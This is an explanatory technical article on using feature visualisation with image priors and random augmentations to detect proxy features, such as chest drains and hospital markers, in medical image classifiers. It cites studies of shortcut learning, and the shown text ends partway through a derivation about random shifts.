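# Auditing image classifiers for proxy features with feature visualisation under random augmentation

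## What proxy features are and why test accuracy can miss them

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax" for a chest X-ray. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose developers fit millions of internal numbers, called weights, to a large collection of labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand. The fitting favours any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not it has to do with the disease. A *proxy feature* is an image property that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the developers want the classifier to detect. Researchers also use the terms shortcut, spurious correlation and confounder.

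Feature visualisation is one way to look for proxy features. An optimisation procedure alters an image step by step until a chosen part of the network responds strongly to it, and an auditor inspects the result. If the image that most raises the "pneumothorax" score contains tubing, the classifier may be using tubing as a proxy. On its own, the procedure usually produces meaningless noise, so practitioners add an image prior and random augmentations. An image prior is any constraint or penalty that pushes the image towards the statistics of real images. Random augmentations shift, rotate, rescale, crop or add noise to the image at each step.

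### From an image to a score

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding one number for brightness or three for colour. These numbers form the classifier's input, x. The network passes them through a series of layers made up of many units, and each unit computes one number from the output of earlier layers. That number is the unit's *activation*. The final layer produces one score for each class, the *logit*, and a formula called the softmax converts the logits z into probabilities p:

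pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the logits are 2 for pneumothorax and 0 for no pneumothorax, the probability of pneumothorax is 0.88. Logits of 7 and 5 also give 0.88, because the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, treats a logit as the amount of evidence the network has detected for a class, and a probability as how likely the class is given all the evidence.

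The *gradient* of a logit with respect to the input has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the logit would change if that value rose slightly. A positive entry means that a slight increase in the value would raise the logit. Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights. An audit keeps the weights fixed and changes only the image.

### The chest drain

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall. The drain shows up clearly on an X-ray, but the collapse can be subtle. Suppose every patient with a pneumothorax in a hospital's archive already had a drain at the time of the X-ray, and no other patient had one. A classifier fitted to this archive can reach a low error by detecting the collapse, the drain or some mixture, because the labels fit both equally well. A classifier that detected only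 drains would miss untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

Developers normally guard against bad surprises with a held-out test set, a random portion of the images that they keep out of training. A random portion of this archive has the same correlation as the rest. Write y = 1 for an image with a pneumothorax and d = 1 for an image with a drain. If d = y in every test image, then for any classifier f

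P(f(x) = y) = P(f(x) = d)

so accuracy at recognising pneumothorax and accuracy at recognising drains are the same number. The invented counts below compare a classifier that responds only to the collapsed lung with one that responds only to the drain. The matched test set comes from the archive, and the balanced one contains all four combinations in equal numbers.

| X-rays | Matched set: images | Lung classifier correct | Drain classifier correct | Balanced set: images | Lung classifier correct | Drain classifier correct |
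|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 100 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 0 | – | – | 100 | 95 | 2 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 0 | – | – | 100 | 95 | 2 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 100 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| All | 200 | 190 (95%) | 196 (98%) | 400 | 380 (95%) | 200 (50%) |

On the matched set, the drain classifier is more accurate by three percentage points, so a developer who chose by accuracy would choose it. Collecting more images from the same archive would only make the 98% estimate more precise, because the archive contains no images for the two middle rows, which would expose the fault.

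The effect also appears in real archives, though less cleanly. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier for ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set for the presence of one. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the positive test cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated.

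That gap does not by itself prove that the classifier used the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the cases with drains to be labelled more accurately, which would also raise the score. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. In pneumothorax models for two public datasets, the predicted probability of disease was consistently higher when a drain was present, both in patients with a pneumothorax and in those without one. Better labels for the positive cases cannot explain the higher probabilities in the negative ones, although patients with drains may differ from other patients in other ways.

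### Documented proxies in medical images

The hospital where an X-ray was taken can be a proxy. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a classifier on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). The classifier reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two-hospital test set. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of both the NIH and the Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view, but most regions of an image were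 enough on their own to identify the hospital.

In the same study, Zech and colleagues tested cause more directly by assembling groups of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varying only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The internal gain is large, and it came only from a stronger link between hospital and label.

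Classifiers that detect COVID-19 in radiographs are an even more extreme example. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint, October 2020; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to the University of Washington's Allen School, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a popular kind of training set. All the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another, so the source predicted the label perfectly. Classifiers trained on this set had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images but 0.76 on outside data. For classifiers trained on a second dataset, whose positive and negative images came from a single region, the AUC fell from 0.995 on held-out images to 0.70 on outside data.

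To identify the cues responsible, the team swapped laterality markers, the letters that show left and right on an X-ray, between a positive and a negative image. This lowered the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the positive image by a factor of about 280, significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. The prediction was still positive, so the marker was one of several influences.

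A test at another hospital exposed these proxies, but it can miss others. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a property such as the patient's sex may correlate with the disease at both hospitals, so the classifier would keep its score while still relying on the proxy. Chest drains are likely to pose the same problem, since hospitals everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax.

Certification has not always caught such faults either. M3 India's *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2019) summarises a test by Winkler, Fink and colleagues of a certified melanoma classifier that was on the European market as a medical device. They used a small sample of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. The proxy was gentian violet, the ink surgeons use to mark skin, which raised the false-positive rate on benign moles by about 40%. Heat maps linked the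 extra false positives to the blue marks. The investigators suspected that the melanoma images used in training had often contained ink.

These studies date from 2018 to 2021, and the networks in use have changed since then, but the problem remains. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built the table's matched archive from 576 real X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither. They fitted a simple classifier on top of RAD-DINO, a network already trained on radiographs, and tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 33.3%, against 56.0% for the same classifier fitted to balanced data. The balanced figure is barely better than guessing, so the task was hard even without the drain, and the researchers created the perfect correlation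 on purpose. The experiment shows that using a modern pretrained network does not protect against this kind of proxy, but not how common such proxies are in products.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, found several distinct spatial patterns of shortcut use within single datasets, including datasets of chest X-rays and skin lesions. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that process medical images together with text and have good average scores despite failing on particular diagnoses.

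One remedy is to break test results down by subgroup, as the radiologist did with the drains, but someone must first think of the subgroup. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that this approach misses image characteristics that clinical logs do not record. Software can instead search for clusters of images with high error rates. Achara and colleagues observe that such a cluster may identify the vulnerable images without revealing which cue the model uses in them.

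### Searching for an image instead of collecting one

Feature visualisation starts from the network rather than from a set of test images. In its simplest form it is the solution of

x∗ = argmax f(x)

where f(x) is the number under study, for instance the pneumothorax logit, and x∗ is the image that makes it as large as possible. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit this formulation to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, whose work dates from 2009. Nobody can try every possible image, so the usual method is gradient ascent. It begins with an image of random pixels and repeats the update

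xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂f/∂x

in which ε is a small step size and the gradient is taken at the current image xₜ. Each update nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the logit. The procedure stops after a set number of steps or once the response is high enough, and it generally finds a strong image rather than the strongest one that exists.

A *saliency map* uses the same gradient to mark the pixels or regions of an existing image that most affect the classifier's output for it. The heat maps in the melanoma study were saliency maps. A saliency map can show that the corner of a particular X-ray mattered, but an auditor needs a suitable X-ray first and must still work out what about the corner mattered. If the classifier misses an untreated pneumothorax because the X-ray shows no drain, the map can't highlight the missing drain.

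x∗ is useful to an auditor because it requires no example of the fault. Nobody has to supply an X-ray that shows a drain without disease or disease without a drain, annotate drains, or suspect them beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues add that with a strong image prior the method can work without the training set, which a developer may be unable or unwilling to share. It still needs the network's weights or some other way to obtain gradients.

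*Feature Visualization* also claims that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. A bird and the branch under it tend to appear together in photographs, but an optimised image need include the branch only if it raises the score. Fel and colleagues trained a network to tell landbirds from waterbirds on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Images optimised for the two logits, using an image prior, showed mainly tree branches and water. After the researchers retrained the network to ignore the background, the optimised images showed birds, and accuracy in the worst group rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. However, the researchers already knew that the original network relied on the background, and they did not measure whether a viewer without that knowledge would have reached the same conclusion from the images.

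The equation also has a serious weakness in practice. When Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" output of a standard classifier with no constraint on the image, they obtained high-frequency noise that the network classified as a bell pepper and that no person would recognise as one. And even a clear picture of a drain would establish only that drawing a drain raises the logit, not how far the classifier depends on drains when it reads a patient's X-ray. An audit therefore takes more than solving for x∗:

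1. Choose the part of the network to maximise, and the image prior.
2. Set the random augmentations.
3. Check that the network processes the optimised image as it processes real ones.
4. Look for features that the strongest image leaves out.
5. Turn what the image seems to show into a claim, and test it on real X-rays.
6. Weigh the reading against how often people find known faults from such images.
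7. Corroborate the suspected proxy with other methods.
8. Decide what the evidence is worth in a regulated approval.

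## Choosing the target and the image prior

The target is the number that gradient ascent increases, f(x) in the equation above. Many images give a high f(x), and the image prior determines which one the search returns. An auditor chooses both the target and the prior before gradient ascent starts, and either choice can determine whether a chest drain appears in the final image.

### Logit, probability, margin or internal unit

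At the output of the network, the auditor can maximise either a class logit or a class probability. Because the probability comes from a softmax over all the logits, the search can raise it by lowering the logits of the other classes. Suppose a skin classifier gives an image logits of 1 for melanoma, 4 for mole and 4 for wart, so that the probability of melanoma is 0.02. If the search lowers the other two logits to −2, the probability rises to 0.91, although the melanoma logit is still 1. The image would then show only evidence against moles and warts, with no features that the classifier associates with melanoma.

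Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose the logit for this reason when they made some of the first such images for a classifier of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They also tried the probability and got less distinct pictures. Suppression may not be the whole explanation, though. The gradient of the probability of class k is

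∂pₖ/∂x = pₖ (∂zₖ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x)

and the factor pₖ in front makes it tiny while the class is improbable, as it usually is at the start. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this factor spoiled the pictures, and they favour the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient lacks it. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried an equivalent reformulation and saw no improvement, so the cause is still unclear.

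According to Nguyen and colleagues, an image that maximises ImageNet's "hartebeest" logit is likely to raise the "impala" logit as well, sometimes by more, because the two antelopes look alike. Such an image may not show anything specific to the hartebeest. One remedy is to maximise one logit while minimising the other. In a skin classifier with many classes, an auditor could maximise the melanoma logit minus the mole logit to see how the classifier distinguishes the two.

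With only two classes the choice is simpler. Write z₁ for the pneumothorax logit, z₀ for the other logit, and m = z₁ − z₀ for the difference between them, the margin. The softmax reduces to p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), and

∂p₁/∂x = p₁ (1 − p₁) ∂m/∂x

So the gradients of the probability and the margin point in the same direction and differ only in size, by the factor p₁(1 − p₁). This factor is 0.25 at m = 0 and about 275 times smaller at m = −7 or m = 7. A search on the probability is therefore very slow at both ends, where almost any penalty in the objective will outweigh the gradient. A search on the margin avoids this because its gradient isn't scaled by that factor.

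The margin, z₁ − z₀, is a better target than the pneumothorax logit z₁ alone. If higher contrast raised both logits equally, a search on z₁ could return a high-contrast image whose contrast had no effect on the diagnosis. Equal changes in the two logits cancel in the margin. The margin can also rise because z₀ falls, but in a two-class model this affects the diagnosis as much as an equal rise in z₁, and the auditor can record both logits at the end to see which one changed. Many chest X-ray models have a single output per disease, which is already a margin and which a sigmoid converts into a probability.

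The search is worth running a second time to minimise the margin. Pneumonia was rare in the NIH images that Zech and colleagues used, so anything typical of an NIH X-ray was evidence against it. Such a proxy would appear in the image for the negative class, if at all.

The auditor can also maximise the activation of a single internal unit at one position, or of a channel, which is the same detector applied at every position. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a later Distill article, explains that a channel target fills the whole image with copies of the preferred pattern. It is hard to know which of several thousand units to inspect, and finding one that responds to tubing does not prove that the pneumothorax output depends on tubing.

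*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) narrowed the choice by tracing a class score back through the network to the three channels that contributed most to it. For ImageNet's pineapple class, these included detectors for groups of fruit. Görgün and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of overfitting, since many training photographs show such groups. For a two-class medical model, then, the margin is the natural first target, and internal channels are useful for investigating a suspected proxy feature.

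### Why unconstrained ascent produces noise

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. The frequency of a wave is the number of cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry broad shading, and high frequencies carry edges, grain and noise. A search with no constraint usually produces high-frequency noise, as in the "bell pepper" image.

Part of the reason is that small changes add up. A 224 × 224 image, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels. If a change too faint to notice adds 0.0002 to the logit at each pixel, the changes together add about 10. Gradient ascent finds such changes easily because it treats every pixel as independent of its neighbours, and nothing in the objective favours an object over a scatter of dots.

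The architecture of the network also contributes. A convolution slides a small filter across the image and computes one number at each position. In a strided convolution, the filter moves by more than one pixel at a time. Take a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row of seven. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice and the others once. If every weight is 1 and every output matters equally, the gradient along the row is

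1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1

Between the ends, it alternates from one pixel to the next, which is the highest frequency a digital image can hold. In two dimensions the result is a checkerboard. Pooling has a similar effect. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest number in each small block, so in a 2 × 2 block one position receives all of the gradient and the other three receive none. A network with several such layers produces several of these patterns in the gradient, and each step of the ascent adds them to the image.

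Olah and colleagues describe strides and pooling as an important part of the cause of the checkerboard noise and say that they do not fully understand the rest. An auditor would be wrong to treat all high-frequency content as an artefact, because the noise does raise the logit and some real proxies look much like it. For example, the hospital cues that Zech and colleagues found across most of the X-ray may have come partly from texture or processing. Every prior that removes the checkerboard risks removing cues like these too.

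### What a penalty leaves out and what it adds

The simplest priors subtract a penalty R(x) from the target:

x∗ = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The effect on a proxy follows from the formula. Adding a feature to the image is worthwhile only if it raises f by more than it raises λR. If a drain would raise the margin by 3 and the penalty by 4, the best image has no drain, even though the classifier relies on drains. Conversely, a feature that has no effect on the classifier will appear if it lowers the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues give this a probabilistic reading, in which R(x) is the negative logarithm of how probable the image is under the prior. On that reading, a prior conceals proxies that it treats as improbable and adds details that it treats as typical.

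Simonyan and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared pixel values, ‖x‖². They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result, so in effect they penalised departures from the average. Squaring penalises large departures disproportionately. A bright marker of 100 pixels, each 1 unit above the average, receives the same penalty as a faint haze of 10,000 pixels, each 0.1 above it. The metal tokens and letters in the corners of X-rays are small and nearly white, so this penalty discourages them from appearing. It does not specifically suppress high frequencies, because the penalty on each pixel does not depend on its neighbours.

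*Total variation* penalises differences between neighbouring pixels instead:

R(x) = Σᵢⱼ [ (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² ]^(β/2)

The exponent β controls how the penalty treats edges. A sudden jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty for any β. A gradual ramp of ten steps of 0.1 adds 3.2 if β is 0.5, 1 if β is 1, and 0.1 if β is 2. The penalty therefore favours flat patches with sharp borders when β is low and blur when β is high. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) recommends a β above 1, which sacrifices some sharpness to remove isolated spikes. Its sequel, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), combines total variation with a penalty on pixel intensity and uses both when maximising activations.

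*Deep Image Prior* (2017) describes total variation as a weak but relatively unbiased prior. Total variation contains no information about which objects go together, so it will not add a drain simply because drains accompany collapsed lungs. However, the drain in a chest X-ray is a thin tube with two long edges, and the main sign of a pneumothorax is often a thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung, so a penalty strong enough to remove noise may remove both the proxy and the sign of disease. Blurring the image slightly at every step has much the same effect. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its strong edges, reduces the problem somewhat.

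### The Fourier parameterisation

Olah and colleagues changed the numbers that the search adjusts. A Fourier transform, written F, converts an image into coefficients, one for each wave, and its inverse F⁻¹ converts the coefficients back. The search adjusts a set of coefficients z, and the image is

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where ⊙ means multiplying item by item and w is a fixed list of weights that boosts low frequencies. In photographs, the strength of a wave falls roughly in proportion to 1/frequency, so the usual choice for w is close to 1/frequency as well.

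The formula can produce any image and leaves the target unchanged, but it changes how quickly coarse and fine detail develop. In plain gradient ascent, the weight acts twice, once when the gradient passes back to z and again when z becomes an image. For the same gradient, a wave of 100 cycles therefore grows about 10,000 times more slowly than a wave of one cycle. Adam, the optimiser used in *Feature Visualization*, evens out the step sizes, which brings the ratio closer to 100. Broad shapes form first, and noise has little time to build up.

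Colour channels need separate treatment because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured the covariance matrix C of the three colours in the training set, factored it as C = LLᵀ, and had the search adjust a vector u that becomes the colour Lu. This step is pointless for grey X-rays but may matter a great deal for skin images. If C comes from ordinary photographs, the search changes brightness quickly but is slow to make unusual shifts of hue, such as a shift to gentian violet, the surgical ink that misled the melanoma classifier. Computing C from skin images would reduce the mismatch.

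It is unclear whether this parameterisation counts as a prior. Olah and colleagues note that high frequencies can still form if the gradient consistently points towards them, and that their images kept improving as they added steps, so the search had not converged. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* adds that an objective usually has many local optima and that changing the parameterisation alters which one the search is likely to reach. In an audit, scanner grain may therefore be missing from an image merely because the search stopped after 2,560 steps, the number used in *Feature Visualization*. A longer run, or a second run on plain pixels, is an easy way to check. Lucent, an open-source library, offers a pixel parameterisation that starts from faint random noise.

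Boosting low frequencies also works less well on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The resulting images had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. The paper did not find this in older networks such as VGG.

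### Fixing the magnitude

The remedy that Fel and colleagues propose, MACO, replaces the slow growth of high frequencies with a strict limit. A Fourier coefficient has two parts. Its magnitude r is the strength of the wave, and its phase φ is the position of the wave's peaks. MACO keeps every magnitude at its average over a collection D of natural images and adjusts only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)), with r = average of |F(x′)| over the images x′ in D

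Optimising only the phases halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need for λ or w. The justification is that people recognised objects mainly by phase in experiments on human vision. Edges appear where the peaks of many waves coincide, so changing the phases alone can still produce a tube, a letter or a lung border. By their own measures, Fel and colleagues found that MACO images were closer to real photographs than earlier Fourier images were.

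Experiments on human vision cannot establish what a classifier responds to, however, and a classifier can easily use magnitude. Suppose the scanner at hospital A adds grain that gives some high frequency an average magnitude of 6, while the average at hospital B is 2. If D contains equal numbers of images from both, r is 4 at that frequency. The images for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" then both have a magnitude of 4 there, so they cannot differ in the grain even if the classifier depends heavily on it. The same applies to overall blur, regular stripes from equipment, and average brightness, which is the magnitude at frequency zero. The limit applies only to the full image, though, so a small region can be grainier than the average, and MACO passes random crops to the classifier. Fel and colleagues concede that a visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal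 spurious features.

A second problem is the choice of D, the collection of images used to compute r. Fel and colleagues used ImageNet, whose photographs of animals and household objects have a different spectrum from X-rays. With that r, the search has to build an image of a chest from waves with the wrong strengths. An auditor can instead compute r from X-rays of the kind that the classifier processes, since the formula accepts any collection. The auditor can also compute a separate r for each hospital, run the search with each, and compare the resulting margins. A large gap would suggest that the classifier responds to the spectrum itself, although nobody appears to have validated this test.

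MACO can also add misleading material. Every wave must keep its full strength, so the image cannot have an empty background, and any part of it that doesn't serve the target is still filled with texture. To help viewers ignore this texture, Fel and colleagues record the gradient at each pixel during the search and make regions with small gradients transparent. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* instead optimises the transparency itself. It places the image over a new random background at each step and uses an objective that rewards transparency, so only regions that matter to the target should stay opaque.

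### Learned generators

A generator is a network G that converts a short list of numbers, the code h, into a realistic image. The search adjusts the code:

h∗ = argmax [ f(G(h)) − R(h) ]

and the result is G(h∗). In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the code has 4,096 numbers. They trained G on ImageNet to reconstruct photographs from the internal activations of a classifier, with an additional training signal that rewarded realism. The images are much more lifelike than those from the penalties above, because the search can return only what G is able to draw.

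This limit causes two problems in an audit. A generator trained without images of chest drains may be unable to draw one. A generator trained on the hospital's own matched archive, where collapsed lungs and drains always appear together, is worse. If it reproduced the archive faithfully, it could draw only both features or neither. A classifier that responds to the lung and one that responds to the drain would then yield the same picture, a collapsed lung with a drain, and the auditor could not tell them apart. A generator trained on balanced data would avoid this, but an auditor with balanced data could measure the classifier's accuracy on it instead.

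Some evidence suggests that generators are more flexible than this argument implies. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, imitating a software bug that accuracy figures might not reveal. Their generator had learned from normal photographs, yet the optimised images showed the swapped colours. They also optimised images to make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and obtained branches without birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned one. Both faults were large, though, and the generator's training photographs contained plenty of branches. A small marker in the corner of an X-ray would be harder to reveal, particularly as *Deep Image Prior* found that learned methods of reconstructing images from activations tend to regress towards the mean, which would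 remove rare details.

Nguyen and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether a detail in the image comes from the generator or the classifier, and they list this as an open problem. Görgün and colleagues raise the same concern about diffusion models, a more recent kind of generator.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Two methods from 2025 aim for recognisable images without a trained generator. In the first, Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build the image from components at many resolutions:

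x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ) )

Each Pᵣ is an image of r × r pixels, from 1 × 1 up to 224 × 224. The procedure enlarges them all to full size, adds them together and applies tanh to keep the pixel values in range. The search adjusts every component at once. Changing the 1 × 1 component shifts the whole image, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at all the pixels. Gradients that alternate in sign across the image cancel out in that sum, while consistent ones accumulate. Broad structure therefore grows quickly, much as in the Fourier parameterisation, and the images have a spectrum close to that of photographs even though the method doesn't impose one.

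The method disfavours scanner grain but doesn't rule it out, because the 224 × 224 component can represent any image by itself. It is also attractive for X-rays because it needs no average spectrum from photographs. But Fort and Whitaker tested it on CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a caption, and not on medical classifiers. They have no full theory of why it works, and some CLIP models gave poor images for no obvious reason.

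Some of Fort and Whitaker's settings would be harmful in an audit. CLIP models respond to written words, so the search tends to spell out the caption in the image. They suppressed this by giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight in the target. Laterality markers, one of the proxies in the COVID-19 classifiers, are also letters. A similar term in a medical audit could erase them. Fort and Whitaker also averaged the gradients of three models, which would dilute a proxy that only one of them used. They report that a single model is sufficient, and an auditor should use only the model under examination.

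### VITAL

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, departs further from the original equation. It searches for an image whose internal activations have the same distribution as those of about 50 real reference images, rather than one that maximises a response. For a class target, the reference images are a random selection from that class.

The procedure compares the image's activations with reference values separately for each channel, in several layers. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are 3, 0 and 9, and the sorted reference values are 0, 1 and 4. The procedure matches the values by rank, so the three positions receive the targets 1, 0 and 4. The loss is the mean squared difference, (4 + 0 + 25)/3, or about 9.7, and the search reduces it by changing the pixels. With several reference images, the procedure first averages their sorted values. Older methods often repeated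 a bell pepper all over the image. Here, that repetition raises the loss because it creates more high activations than a real photograph has.

VITAL's images are easier to recognise than MACO's. A separate CLIP model correctly classified 66.6% of the images VITAL generated from a ResNet50, a widely used classifier, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. In a study, 58 participants also gave VITAL's images the best ratings.

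For finding proxies, however, recognisability is the wrong measure. In the standard version for classes, the loss does not include the class logit. If every reference X-ray of a pneumothorax contains a drain, some channels in the early layers will respond to the drain's edges. Matching those channels will tend to produce a drain in the image, whether or not the pneumothorax output depends on one. Görgün and colleagues showed how strongly the image depends on the reference set by adding images from outside the class to it. With 5, 10 and 20 such images, CLIP's accuracy fell to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%. The ResNet50 under study still assigned at least 99.8% of the visualisations to the intended class, so its outputs did not reveal the contamination.

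VITAL has an option that partly corrects this. Before comparing distributions, it multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the target. For a mushroom class, the standard version drew the whole mushroom, while the weighted version concentrated on the cap. Görgün and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between images that are understandable to people and faithful to the model. They leave the weighting off by default for classes, but an auditor should turn it on, remembering that the relevance scores are approximate.

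### Selecting a prior for an audit

Olah and colleagues place priors on a spectrum. Weak priors avoid misleading correlations but produce images unlike anything the network meets in use, while strong priors produce more realistic images but can introduce misleading correlations. When auditing for proxy features, the errors from strong priors are harder to correct. An auditor who suspects that a weak prior has obscured something can rerun the search with different settings, but a drain that comes from a generator or reference set looks exactly like one the classifier has learned to use.

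For the pneumothorax model, a sensible starting point is therefore the margin as the target and the Fourier or multi-resolution parameterisation, with any image statistics computed from X-rays. A further run on plain pixels can check for grain, and MACO or VITAL can help make an unclear shape recognisable. If tubing appears under several priors with different assumptions, it is less likely to be the product of any one of them. The procedure should not force the edges of the image to be black, a constraint that *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* mentions as a simple example, because technicians place their markers there.

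| Prior | What it assumes | What it can conceal | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain pixels) | All images are equally plausible | Any proxy, under noise | High-frequency patterns from strides and pooling |
| Penalty on pixel values | Pixels stay close to the average image | Small, bright objects such as metal tokens and letters | Faint, widespread haze |
| Total variation | Neighbouring pixels are similar | Thin tubes, fine text, scanner grain | Flat patches or blur |
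| Fourier with boosted low frequencies | Strength falls with frequency, and colours vary as in the training images | Grain and unusual hues, if the search stops early | Broad shading and repeated patterns |
| MACO | Every wave has its average natural strength | Grain, stripes, blur and brightness that differ between hospitals | Background texture, and the look of photographs if the average comes from them |
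| Learned generator | The image resembles the generator's training data | Anything the generator cannot draw | Objects that accompany the disease in the training data |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis | Structure is consistent across resolutions | Fine grain, and text if the target penalises it | Style that extra caption terms introduce |
| VITAL | Activations are distributed as in the reference images | Proxies absent from the reference images | Drains or backgrounds common in the reference images |

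## Setting the random augmentations

Random augmentations make the search favour images that keep a high score when altered at random, whereas an image prior restricts which images the search can return. According to *Feature Visualization*, even small random changes suppress noise very effectively, especially alongside a prior that targets high frequencies. The same changes can also suppress proxy features, and their type and size determine which ones disappear.

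### Maximising an average

Let t be a random transformation, such as a shift of three pixels to the left, and let T be the collection from which the procedure draws it. The objective becomes the expected activation:

x∗ = argmax E[ f(t(x)) ], with t drawn at random from T

E is the average over the transformations in T, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a speckled pattern raises the pneumothorax margin by 9, but only at one exact position, while a drawing of a tube raises it by 4 at any position. Without augmentation, the search favours the speckles. If T contains shifts of −1, 0 and 1 pixel with equal probability, the speckles raise the margin by only 3 on average, while the tube still raises it by 4.

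*Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual justification for augmentation, which is that different views of the same image should receive similar scores. This assumption is reasonable for a classifier that detects a tube anywhere in the frame, but wrong for one that relies on a mark in a particular corner.

The full loop is short:

```
x ← random noise
repeat N times:
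    choose a random transformation t from T
    y ← t(x)                        (the transformed copy)
    g ← ∂f/∂y                       (the gradient for the copy)
    h ← Jᵀg, where J = ∂y/∂x        (the gradient pulled back to x)
    x ← x + ε·h
return x
```

The fourth line of the loop is necessary because the network processes the copy y, but the update has to change the original x. If t moved the image three pixels to the left, this line pulls the gradient back by moving it three pixels to the right. For a rotation, it turns the gradient back by the same angle. For a crop, it gives every pixel outside the crop a gradient of zero, so those pixels do not change in that step. Added noise leaves the gradient unchanged. Neural network software does this calculation automatically. With a Fourier parameterisation, the software also pulls h back from the pixels to the coefficients. With a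 penalty, it also subtracts the gradient of λR(x).

Each step uses one random transformation, so its gradient is a rough estimate of the average gradient over all the transformations. Over hundreds of steps, the errors largely cancel. A procedure can also average over several transformed copies within a step. Ghiasi and colleagues averaged over up to 32 copies and found that using more gave slightly better images, although one or two already gave satisfactory ones.

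### What random shifts do to the gradient

Shifts are the most common augmentation, and their effect can be worked out exactly in two simple cases. Write Sₐ for a shift by a pixels and g(x) for the gradient of f at the image x. The procedure shifts the image, takes the gradient and shifts the gradient back. The average over n equally likely shifts is

ḡ(x) = (1/n) Σₐ S₋ₐ g(Sₐx)

In the first case, the gradient is fixed to the network's sampling grid. It is then the same pattern c wherever the image moves, so g(Sₐx) = c for every shift, and

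ḡ(x) = (1/n) Σₐ S₋ₐ c

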